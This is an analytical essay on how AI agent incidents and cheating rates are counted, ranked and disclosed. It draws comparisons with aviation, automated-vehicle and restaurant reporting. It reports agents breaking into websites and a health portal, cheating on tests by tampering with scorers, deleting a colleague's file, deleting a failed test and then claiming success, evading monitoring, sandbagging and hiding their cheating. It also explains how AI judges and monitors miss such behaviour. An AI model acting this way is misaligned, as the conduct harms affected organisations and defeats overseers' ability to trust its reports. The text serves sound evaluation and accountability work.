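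A third kind of total appeared in October. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 groups to its agents' activity. The figure ran to 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can produce many notices, so this count of recipients can't be compared with either of the other totals.

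The events in these totals vary just as much. Seetharaman and colleagues describe spam-like messages that agents left on websites, 53 leaked images from ChatGPT users, and a break-in at an Australian government health data portal. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research group, found an unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education site, apparently by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI also said its models had taken information from two other US agencies' websites but that it found no unauthorised access. I would care far more about the health portal break-in than the spam, but both count equally in a single total.

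### Whether naming makes companies look less and tell less

If a company's incident count rises when it reports failures honestly, public naming might lead it to stop looking for failures or to keep quiet about those it finds. The incentive in the invented example is real, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether naming has this effect.

OpenAI's review gives the objection some support. Citing two people familiar with the process, Seetharaman and colleagues describe it as locked down and shaped by lawyers. Reuters had earlier reported that company lawyers discouraged investigators of the Hugging Face breach from looking into other incidents. OpenAI denies this. Outsiders found many of the incidents first, and in several cases the company had missed its agents' behaviour for months. It learned of the Australian break-in in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when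 it wrote to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was unacceptable.

None of this proves that fear of publicity was the cause. A company with no public critics might have behaved the same way, because lawyers also worry about lawsuits and criminal liability after a break-in, and searching old logs is slow.

A public admission can also make competitors search harder for incidents of their own. Anthropic says it began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day, published them within a week and urged other developers to check their own records. Google and Meta also reported similar behaviour after looking for it. It probably helped that OpenAI had gone first, because a company that admits to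 something its rival has already admitted is less likely to be the sole focus of attention.

OpenAI also published more as the attention grew. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting such problems. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which cases to report, and later discoveries by outsiders suggest that these six were a small part of the total.

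Naming seems more likely to discourage companies from reporting incidents than from looking for them. A company has its own reasons to find out what its agents are doing, particularly when they might break into its servers, but it has fewer reasons to tell everyone else. Still, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive it can be to find out. A law that punishes late reporting but doesn't require monitoring therefore gives an unscrupulous company a reason to stay ignorant.

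Haste also affects what companies report. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its makers intend. By September, it had concluded that its models had ignored strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It blamed the thin early analysis partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Anyone who had copied the July account into a database would have had to revise it.

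Publishers can reduce the penalty companies face for reporting their own incidents by recording who found each incident and listing self-reported cases separately. Readers of Felony Bench can infer some of this from the source column, but not from the bar chart at the top. Companies may also disclose more when they aren't named, although there is little evidence of this in AI beyond the two anonymous cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Aviation has far more experience with withholding names.

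### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United had an internal reporting programme and warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

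The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the system instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a description of a mistake or hazard.
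2. Analysts with aviation experience read it, and may call the reporter for more detail.
3. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which then serves as proof of filing.
4. If the problem is urgent, NASA sends an alert to the people who can fix it. It also publishes many of the de-identified reports in a searchable database.

The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for an unintentional violation if the person files a report within ten days and hasn't committed another violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

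NASA's confidential aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes under these conditions, but weaker evidence that the system makes flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how often something happens, since they are voluntary and some people report more than others. The best-known confidential system therefore hasn't solved the problem of counts either, and mostly operates without them.

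In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected pilots and air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported and kept the reports confidential. The country's air traffic control provider had about 15 reports the year before and more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Flying in Denmark can't have become sixty times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from greater willingness to report. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so confidentiality can't explain the whole increase.

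However, a confidential report gives outsiders nothing to act on. Customers can't avoid a company they can't identify, journalists can't ask it what went wrong, and victims may never learn whom to sue. If publicity works by making companies expect consequences, confidentiality removes those consequences as well as the fear of them.

The reply is stronger for AI than for aviation. NASA's system protects individual workers, most of whom have little control over aircraft design or airline schedules, whereas a confidential system for AI developers would protect the companies that control the risk. Anonymity would also be hard to maintain, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies with the most capable models. Readers could have guessed which company was behind a report of hundreds of agents attacking a site that hosts AI models, even if the report hadn't named it.

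Aviation also kept naming those involved in accidents, even though it keeps near-miss reports confidential. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in public and identifies the airline, the aircraft and the operator's mistakes. A similar system for AI agents would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health portal in public reports that name those involved, and let companies share failed escape attempts in confidence. The lessons from those attempts would still have to reach other developers, or the industry would repeat United's mistake.

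### What the law requires companies to report

Current laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) keep most incident reports from the public, but they don't offer companies the leniency that pilots get for reporting their own mistakes.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for a report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
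| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Annual reports from a new state office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Without undue delay | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Usually 15 days, sooner for deaths and major disruption | No routine publication |

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four things: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The threshold for catastrophe is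 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

That definition leaves out nearly everything on Felony Bench, and it would also exclude a deleted customer database, however expensive the loss. It used to be wider, but lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law didn't cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen the law.

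The report can be short, but it must give the date, the nature of the incident and whether a frontier model was involved, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). State officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Members of the public can submit reports too, according to the official digest reproduced by Sidley Austin. They can't read the ones companies send, because the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts these from the state's public records law. It calls instead for an "anonymized and aggregated" account from the Office of Emergency Services each year from 1 January 2027. The public will therefore learn roughly what happened but not which models were involved, as CalMatters (2025) observed. This is better than no reporting, because a regulator with the full report can still act, but it doesn't help a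 customer choose between two agents.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach in many respects but allows only 72 hours for a report. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

Two European rules on reporting serious AI incidents are easy to confuse. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to tell national authorities about serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Article 73 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules on which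 it depends until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Only Article 55 applied when The Next Web wrote in September that Europe already required serious incident reporting.

A coding or office agent usually falls outside Article 73 of the EU AI Act because its use isn't on the high-risk list. If its underlying model comes under Article 55, the model's developer must report serious incidents, but the smaller company that built the harness generally doesn't have to. As a result, nobody is required to report many of the ordinary failures in incident databases to the authorities.

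### Crash reports for automated vehicles

US rules for automated vehicles come much closer to a compulsory public record that names companies. Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The requirement covers driverless cars and cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash can count if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company isn't exempt just because its software handed back control at the last moment. NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name.

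The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months. Teslas were involved in 273 of them, and Honda came second with 90. Tesla had a very large number of such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned readers about both differences. The order required companies, at least on paper, to disclose the crashes they knew about, but it didn't correct for differences in crash detection or miles driven.

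The published reports can also omit the most useful part, the written narrative of the crash. A company can claim that the narrative is confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Tesla did this for years, so readers could see that one of its cars had hit something in a given city and month, but not how it happened. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, generally left its narratives readable. This gave critics far more material on Waymo, so it was penalized for being open even though reporting was compulsory.

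Someone also needs to check compulsory reports. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had already hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. This omission was easier to catch than most because there was video of the crash and several authorities were already asking questions.

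NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so its data alone can't give a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless miles, and its researchers have combined them with the crash reports. Over 56.7 million miles through January 2025, they found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers on the same kinds of roads. Waymo's staff did the analysis and chose the human benchmark, but outsiders can check much of it because the crash records are public. Outsiders can't do the same analysis for a company that doesn't publish comparable mileage.

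Changes in reporting rules can also affect the totals. In June 2025 NHTSA gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones. A company's total could fall after that date without its cars getting any safer.

The regulator can still use imperfect reports. NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in 2024 after collecting 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations, some involving gates and chains. Waymo changed its software and in 2025 recalled about 1,200 vehicles. A handful of similar crashes revealed a fault, though they couldn't show whether Waymo was safer than anyone else.

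AI agents have no agreed unit of use equivalent to miles driven for cars. Runs, the obvious choice, vary enormously in length. Those in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, whereas an agent that files an email may finish in seconds. Hours of work would be fairer, though an hour spent reading documents carries less risk than an hour with the password to a live database. The number of actions an agent takes with real credentials might be the closest equivalent, and companies could probably count these actions from logs they already keep.

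## How test results become scores and rankings

An incident count depends on how much people use an agent and how hard they look for its mistakes. A test avoids most of this problem because the tester gives every agent the same jobs and knows how many times each one tried. Gray Swan, the security company behind the Frontier Hazard Tracker, published cheating rates from such a test on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, cheating in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last, at 62.8%.

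A gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance or the test's design. But many models in the table are much closer together, and whether those smaller gaps reflect real differences depends on the number of runs, the accuracy of the judging and the choice of scenarios.

### From one run to a rank

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in a build cache that several teams share. A build cache stores files so that programmers don't have to rebuild the same software every time. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

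A run like that becomes a place in the table as follows:

1. Gray Swan writes scenarios in which an agent can do an ordinary job properly or take a shortcut. There are 25, spread over 11 environments, the simulated settings in which the agents work.
2. Each agent attempts every scenario several times, because the same agent can behave differently on identical jobs.
3. A judge labels each run as cheating or not. In tests like this the judge can be a person, a simple script or another AI model.
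4. Gray Swan takes the share of cheating runs in each scenario and averages the 25 shares.
5. It sorts the models from lowest to highest.

Faisal counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Deleting the other team's file belongs in the test, even though some people would call it careless rather than dishonest, because the team loses its file either way. But someone who reads "cheated" in a headline will probably imagine something more cunning.

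The habit is worth measuring. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completed tasks, and NIST, the US standards agency, explains that badly designed tasks can teach a model to earn the reward in unintended ways. In August research that Faisal cites, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Gray Swan tested 20 models. These are the scores that its main page and Faisal give for 13 of them:

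| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

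The scores don't support a ranking of companies, even though OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the lowest-scoring models. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which covers most of the table, so a customer who picked or avoided Google because of a headline would know very little about the agent they were getting. The harness also matters, as OpenAI's ExploitGym figures suggested, so the scores apply only to the setup that Gray Swan used.

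The ranking also changes with the type of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Averaging hides other differences. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats a fifth of the time in five scenarios and never in the rest. The first agent's owner could keep it away from that kind of job, but the second agent's owner wouldn't know where to expect trouble. The average also gives every scenario the same weight, so deleting a colleague's work counts no more than a harmless shortcut.

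### What a few runs can show

According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. Suppose for now that each of the 25 scenarios had only one variant, so that an agent did 25 × 5 = 125 runs, and that the runs were independent, like coin tosses. One cheating run would give a score of 0.8%, and five would give 4%, about the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The agent's true rate, meaning the rate we would see after an enormous number of runs, could be some way from either score. The Wilson interval is a standard way of finding a plausible range. For a score p from n runs, the ends of the 95% interval are

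[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Cheating runs out of 125 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.1% to 4.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 1.7% to 9.0% |
| 78 | 62.4% | 54% to 70% |

The last row is far from the first two, so even 125 runs are enough to distinguish the top of the table from the bottom. The intervals for the first two rows overlap, but that doesn't prove the two agents are equally honest, so it's better to compare them directly. If both had the same true rate and cheated six times between them, a split at least as uneven as one and five would happen by luck in about one comparison out of five, so this result is weak evidence for ranking one above the other. With 500 independent runs each and the same two scores, the intervals would be 0.3% to 2.0% and 2.6% to 6.1%, and we could be fairly confident about the order.

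Gray Swan's real test can't consist of 125 equally weighted runs, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and the two Claude models' 4.1% are not. At least some scenarios probably have several variants. For example, an agent that cheated in one of five runs in one scenario and one of fifteen in another would average 1.07%, which rounds to Sol's score. Very little separates a model from first place. GPT-6.2 Astra's whole score is equivalent to cheating in a fifth of the runs of a single scenario.

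More runs should give a narrower interval, but Faisal reports one of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, barely narrower than the one in the 125-run example. One likely reason is that the runs aren't independent. All runs of the cache scenario contain the same temptation and the same instructions, so an agent that deletes the wrong file once is likely to do it again, and later runs add less information than the first.

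Statisticians often allow for this by working out an effective number of runs:

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike runs of the same scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than any other two runs) to 1 (identical). With 125 runs, five per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of runs is about 42, and a score of 4% has an interval of roughly 1% to 15%. If the agent does the same thing in every run of a scenario, there are only 25 independent observations and the interval is 0.7% to 19.5%. Scenarios in the same environment may also resemble each other, which would widen the interval further. A tester with money for more runs will usually learn more by writing new scenarios than by repeating old ones.

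This matters most for predicting how an agent will behave on jobs outside the test. Someone who only cares about these 25 scenarios can repeat them until the result is as precise as they like.

### How far to trust a rank

Rankings are less reliable than the scores behind them, because a small change in score can move an agent past several others. If two agents have true cheating rates of 1% and 3%, and each is tested on 125 independent runs, the one that cheats three times as often will get the better score about 8% of the time and tie about 10% of the time. In a table of 20 agents, some pairs will almost certainly be in the wrong order.

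The statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter made this argument about school and hospital league tables in 1996, and wanted the tables to show their uncertainty. On the tracker, Claude Opus 5.5's interval of 1.2% to 7.8% runs from just above GPT-6.2 Sol's score to just below Gemini 4 Neon's. Those two scores are also uncertain, so Opus 5.5 could belong in first place or outside the top seven.

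Gray Swan could fix much of this by publishing bands instead of exact ranks. Astra, Sol and the two newest Claude models might share the top band, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would be in the bottom band on almost any method. Because all the agents face the same 25 scenarios, Gray Swan could also compare two agents scenario by scenario, which removes the noise that comes from some scenarios being more tempting than others. Bands would make a less interesting headline than a winner, but developers shouldn't be credited or blamed for changes in rank that come from luck.

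### Who decides that an agent cheated

The intervals above assume that every run is labeled correctly. To label a run, a person or an AI model has to read what the agent did, and an agent can produce a huge amount of text. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, for example, were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity, and went from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. People can't read that much text, so testers increasingly use AI models as judges.

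There are other methods for simple cases. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems with deliberate opportunities to cheat, combines four:

- **Hidden tests.** The agent's program must also pass tests that the agent never saw. A program that merely contains the answers to the visible tests will usually fail, though so may an honest program with a bug.
- **File checks.** A script looks for changes to the test files. This catches tampering and nothing else.
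- **An AI judge.** A language model reads the run and gives a verdict.
- **Human review.** A person reads the run.

The best automated method for detecting cheating depended on whether the tester wanted to keep cheating from distorting a score or to find every instance. A leaderboard that ranks agents by cheating needs both few misses and few false alarms, which is harder to achieve than either alone.

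OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives figures from a recent study of AI judges. GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking but missed some subtle cases. The judges did worse on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, catching 71% to 81% of cases, all of them synthetic. They also raised three false alarms for every two real catches, so most flags were wrong.

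A judge that catches nearly all cheating can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags, because honest runs are far more common than dishonest ones. If 2% of 100,000 runs involve cheating, a judge with a 98% catch rate catches 1,960 of the 2,000 cheating runs. If it also wrongly flags about 3% of the 98,000 honest runs, it produces roughly 3,000 false alarms alongside those 1,960 correct flags, which is close to the study's ratio.

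The effect on a leaderboard is uneven:

published rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

| True rate | Published rate with 98% caught and 3% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 4.1% | 6.9% |
| 62.8% | 62.7% |

The judge's mistakes barely change the worst agent's score but more than quadruple the best agent's. The second agent cheats five times as often as the first, but its published rate is less than twice as high.

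Gray Swan's judging must be much more careful than this. If it had wrongly flagged 3% of GPT-6.2 Astra's honest runs, Astra could hardly have scored as low as 0.8%. But the judging could still miss some cheats, and this could affect the order if some agents cheat less visibly than others. An agent that cheats openly in 4% of runs would rank below one that cheats in 6% but is caught in only half of those runs.

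Whoever runs a leaderboard also has to decide how suspicious a run must look before it is flagged. The judge in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods of spotting reward hacking, gives a probability from 0 to 100 that a user would want the run flagged. Its instructions also count flattery of evaluators and sandbagging as gaming. A leaderboard with that definition and a threshold of 30 could report very different rates of flagged runs from one with a narrow definition and a threshold of 80, even with the same transcripts and judge.

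A judge that reads one run at a time will miss some cheating. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that certain failures appear only when an auditor looks at many runs together. At Hugging Face, one transcript might have shown an agent leaving a note on a message board, but it took hundreds to show a joint attack. A leaderboard that keeps its agents apart and grades each run alone doesn't test for that kind of behaviour.

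Using an AI model to run the test can introduce further error. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used a tool in which one model, the auditor, sets up situations for a second model and tries to bring out bad behaviour. When they gave the auditor records of the second model's behaviour on related tests, reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairings of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But a summary of the related test alone also raised the scores, and the effect vanished when they described the same behaviour in different words. The auditor therefore seems to have been responding largely to a hint about what to look for. Two testers could get quite different scores for the same agent because their instructions to the auditor differ by a paragraph.

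### The AI Security Institute's results

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which is a useful contrast because it wasn't designed to rank anyone. It covers hacking tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated system. The tests allow hacking within limits, and AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks a rule, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

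*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of models as five. AISI mentions GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two companies also lead Gray Swan's table. The results don't conflict, because the leading models in Gray Swan's table are newer and were doing ordinary jobs, whereas AISI's were attempting hard hacking tasks.

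AISI charts the percentage of runs in which each model tried to cheat. It found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat, and thinks training methods matter a good deal. The models looked for solutions online, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for answers. In one test, which AISI had mistakenly made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems and set off a security alert.

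AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its judge, another language model, may have missed some attempts. It refined the judge several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much the judge missed by checking it against cheating that staff had found by hand. Many leaderboards would be more useful if they published as much about their judges. Still, "lower bound" is slightly too strong, because false alarms push a rate up. The true rate is certain to be higher only if hardly any false alarms remain.

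Asking the models whether they had cheated wasn't a reliable substitute, because they didn't consistently admit it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. A ranking based on agents' own reports would therefore give better scores to agents that admit less of their cheating.

Constantin's headline is accurate, but "every model cheated" doesn't distinguish a model that tried to cheat once from one that tried constantly. It describes the whole industry and puts little pressure on any particular company.

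### Why one study finds 0.3% and another 37%

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and audited each run individually. Of the runs that passed, 37.1% involved cheating. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs.

Kouremetis concludes that the earlier audits badly underestimated the problem. That may well be right, but the percentages aren't directly comparable, because NIST's 0.3% is a share of logs and the 37.1% is a share of passes. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks and solved 26.1% without cheating, so passes by cheating made up about 15% of all runs, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. Newer models or easier internet access could explain some of the difference, alongside closer auditing.

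The study also tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the strictest of three sets of instructions, which threatened automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning. The 1,518 runs consist of one attempt at each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and 3 sets of instructions. A single model's rate under one set of instructions is therefore based on 23 runs, which is far too few for ranking, although the result for all the models together is much firmer.

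The same dataset can produce very different success rates, depending on whether attempts or participants are counted. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, people tried to make AI models break their rules. About 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. A company could accurately quote the first figure, and its critics the second.

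*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overselling success in around 2% and severe cases of evading monitoring in roughly another 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. These users hadn't deliberately given their agents chances to cheat, whereas a test like Gray Swan's offers a shortcut every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that it cheats on most of the work people give it. Like a crash test, a cheating test creates a risky situation on purpose to compare how different models handle it.

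Developers and researchers can compare Gray Swan's test with other tests of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks in which an agent could skip a check, work out the answer from stray information, or alter the code that graded it. If the same models did well on both tests, readers could be more confident that the scores reflect the models and not Gray Swan's choice of scenarios. Neither test would catch agents that recognise tests and behave better in them.

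### Who pays and who judges

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them. But this also means outsiders can't rerun the test or see whether a scenario was fair, so they have to trust Gray Swan's ranking.

The company does business with the developers it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers evaluations to companies that build leading models, with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a developer publishes about a model. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is also working with Nvidia, which makes models as well as chips, on 12 more benchmarks. Even so, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly on prompt injection.

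Gray Swan also has a tie to OpenAI, whose models it ranked first. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, helps to oversee OpenAI as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, he is one of only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the board of the for-profit business.

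Nothing suggests that Kolter influenced the scores. Random variation could explain OpenAI's lead over Anthropic more easily than any other gap in the table, and its lead over Grok is far too large for a slight bias to have produced. But readers should learn about the connection beside the ranking, not from a campaign site. Gray Swan publishes its data for free, by model and environment, so outsiders can check whether one or two unusual environments account for the result.

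Nonprofit evaluators can also have financial ties to the developers they assess. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, as unrestricted personal donations. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and has done no paid evaluations. Staff who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in one, can't evaluate its systems. Many organisations wouldn't publish these percentages. But the policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so donations from a former employee with a large shareholding in the company wouldn't appear in either figure.

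Wijk and colleagues were not paid for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

Transluce wrote its policy to fit AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts, and bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has serious gaps:

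- Its checklist asks whether staff currently work for the company under test or a direct competitor. It doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers.
- It requires disclosure of a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to control the evaluator.
- It doesn't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back.
- It lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

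Bak-Coleman's point about recent jobs is the most convincing, and the problem is also the easiest to fix. The journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. He gives the example of an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, though the checklist correctly stated that nobody on the team worked there. The example comes from the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so the evaluators seem to have been more open than the standard required. That counts in their favour, but the purpose of a standard is to get this information from evaluators who wouldn't volunteer it.

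The example about competitors is weaker. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that Anthropic has no publicly announced control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require disclosure of the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

Bak-Coleman had earlier criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the industry, and people involved in the project responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. A better defence might be that few people can evaluate these systems well and many of them have worked for a developer, so a strict ban could leave the job to people who know less. That would be a reason to let them take part, but not to leave their last employer undisclosed.

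Testers' hope of being invited back is the hardest problem to solve by disclosure, because the developer controls access to its internal systems. Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access to OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Leaderboards are less exposed to this problem because testers can buy access to a public model like any other customer and publish a bad score without asking the developer.

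Gray Swan could resolve much of the doubt about its table by giving the 25 scenarios, in confidence, to a second group with no ties to OpenAI or its competitors. That group could rerun a few models from each part of the ranking and relabel a sample of the original runs without seeing which model produced them. The scenarios would stay out of the training data, and readers would no longer have to trust a firm that sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

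## What restaurant grades, hospital reports and workplace press releases achieved

An accurate score helps accountability only if it changes what companies do. The best evidence on this comes from restaurants, hospitals and factories, because there are thousands of them and the authorities have sometimes publicised the failings of only one group, or of one group before another.

### Los Angeles restaurant grades

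In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Cities within the county could adopt it later or not at all. Restaurants in a city that hadn't adopted it received a grade card but could choose whether to show it.

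*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards, introduced in 1998, raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

The fall in hospital admissions was the most important result because it seemed to show that kitchens had become cleaner. Higher scores could have meant only that inspectors had become more generous, but that would not have reduced admissions.

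The result was influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the paper came out, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Officials or commentators cited the finding on illness in 61% of the policy debates they identified. Fung, Graham and Weil also relied on Los Angeles when they presented restaurant grades as a model for other disclosure rules.

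### How the illness finding came apart

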